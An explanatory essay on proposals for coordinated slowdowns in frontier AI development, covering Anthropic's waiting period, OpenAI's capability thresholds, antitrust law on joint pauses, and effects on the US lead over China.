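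The speed limit is the most unusual of these. Anthropic says that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on better ones. Freedom Bunker reports that safety research is exempt, and that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. If a developer finished a better model every eight weeks, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of this research for a quarter of the time before the next arrived. With a 60-day wait, the researchers developing better models would always be using one at least one generation behind the latest, and with a 90-day wait, one or two generations behind. The wait would slow progress only to the extent that newer models are more useful for research than older ones. Safety researchers could use each new model sooner, though a developer might be tempted to describe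 borderline work as safety research.

OpenAI answered within hours. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety techniques improve. It also proposed thresholds that no developer could pass without showing adequate safeguards. The main requirement at the first threshold would be that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI complained that it increasingly has to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in an assurance game would make this complaint, though a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make it too.

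OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is easy to compute, and it is hard to dispute when everyone uses the same text and counts tokens in the same way. But in the later stages of training, a model can learn to break into computers without getting better at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity alone could miss the abilities that the thresholds are meant to detect. OpenAI has published its own progress on perplexity, despite the commercial sensitivity, as a first step towards a shared measure.

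#### Rules that already bind rivals alike

Drug companies also gain from speed, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have together set a minimum that no company can profitably go below. They also compare two industry-run schemes. Observers generally consider the American nuclear industry's institute for inspecting its members more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions.

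Laws have begun to set such a minimum for AI developers. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the EU's AI Act requires companies with the riskiest general models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report. California requires disclosure but no testing.

Requiring companies to document their risks may change little. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but can't think of a specification that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that even Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy the California law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. A rule that blocks a release or a training run until someone outside the company approves it would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

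It would also give that outsider a lot of power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. He also fears that developers rich enough to employ many lawyers would write the rules. The second worry is easier to address, because a law can exempt companies whose models are far from the thresholds.

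### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Developers who agree to hold back better models could be limiting output in this sense.

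Four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already made this argument in a proposed class action against the four sellers. Tom's Hardware reports that they trace the alleged agreement to the letter of July 2026 and say the agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable. They will have to prove there was an agreement, because rivals that decide separately to slow down don't break Section 1, and a letter from employees doesn't commit their employers. The plaintiffs don't claim a slowdown is unnecessary. Their lawyer says AI could kill everyone if safety is left to private agreements between companies that profit from it.

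A safety motive might not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a defence based on catastrophic risks that fall mainly on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test it. A company that lost could have to pay three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

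Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and others pause work on similar models.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | Weak, since nobody has to pause |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Moderate | Stronger, because the auditor can check |
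| Developers sign an agreement with each other | High | Strongest, if it includes checks and penalties |

A plaintiff trying to prove an illegal agreement would use the same features that make a pause work, such as a firm commitment, notice to competitors, checks and penalties.

Other lawyers think antitrust law leaves more room for cooperation. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers harmed their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have said that they were writing safety protocols together and that later releases were a side effect. Holland & Knight similarly prefers that companies invest jointly in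 safety research while each sets its own timetable.

Under a joint protocol, a developer that meets the standard early can release early, so companies still compete to be both fast and safe. Under an agreed timetable, a developer gains nothing from having a better safety team. The European Commission once fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. An agreement among AI developers that set a maximum level of care would deserve the same treatment.

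Competition law also leaves many useful kinds of cooperation fairly safe. Felstead lists joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, and shared methods and computing for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and six large companies exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, notes that American regulators had official guidance on collaboration between competitors until 2024 and opened an inquiry on the subject in February 2026. In its response to the inquiry, the center argues that the test should be whether a collaboration harms consumers.

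Developers have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they can slow down together. Law360 reported the government's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel. The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could save the established companies a lot of money on training while their customers kept paying for older models. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin.

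A law would answer most of the objection. Companies that obey it aren't conspiring, and legislators, unlike the companies, have to consider new entrants and customers. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution but, writing in June, saw no sign of one coming. Trump has since called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### Would the lead pass to China?

A common rule in the United States doesn't bind the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept going at the same speed, a six-week halt by every American company would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, and a year-long halt would end it.

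ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the assumption that Chinese developers would keep going at the same speed if American ones slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and save computing power by avoiding dead ends. The newsletter compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they would get less of this help if American developers slowed down.

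On those figures, following a leader saves about seven months, and how far a slowdown sets a developer back depends on its form. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and sells it at once, and Chinese developers match it in July. If the American developer instead holds the model back until July for testing, and nothing leaks, Chinese developers start learning from it six months later and might not catch up until the next January. The delay would widen the true gap from six months to twelve, while the gap between the products on sale would stay at six. In practice the effect would be smaller, because methods also spread through publications, conversations and theft. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue from such delays, but not necessarily to Chinese rivals.

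Limits on computing would reduce the lead more, though by less than the size of the cut suggests, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing falls behind by about 30% of a step. Chinese developers are also short of chips, and Amodei supports three bills intended to restrain them further.

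The slowdowns discussed so far would last months. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, favors pausing research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed, the group would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

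They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If another year or two of research would be enough, as Amodei hopes, American law could provide much of that time without China's consent, but no domestic rule could provide ten years if alignment took that long.

An agreement would also need terms that China could accept. In his first essay, Amodei wrote of widening the American lead, and China Daily, a state newspaper, compared his proposal to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. From Beijing's side, a slowdown combined with tighter limits on chips looks much like an American attempt to stay ahead. The United States could offer to relax some of those limits in exchange for inspections, but it would then be giving up one of its ways to slow China if the agreement failed.
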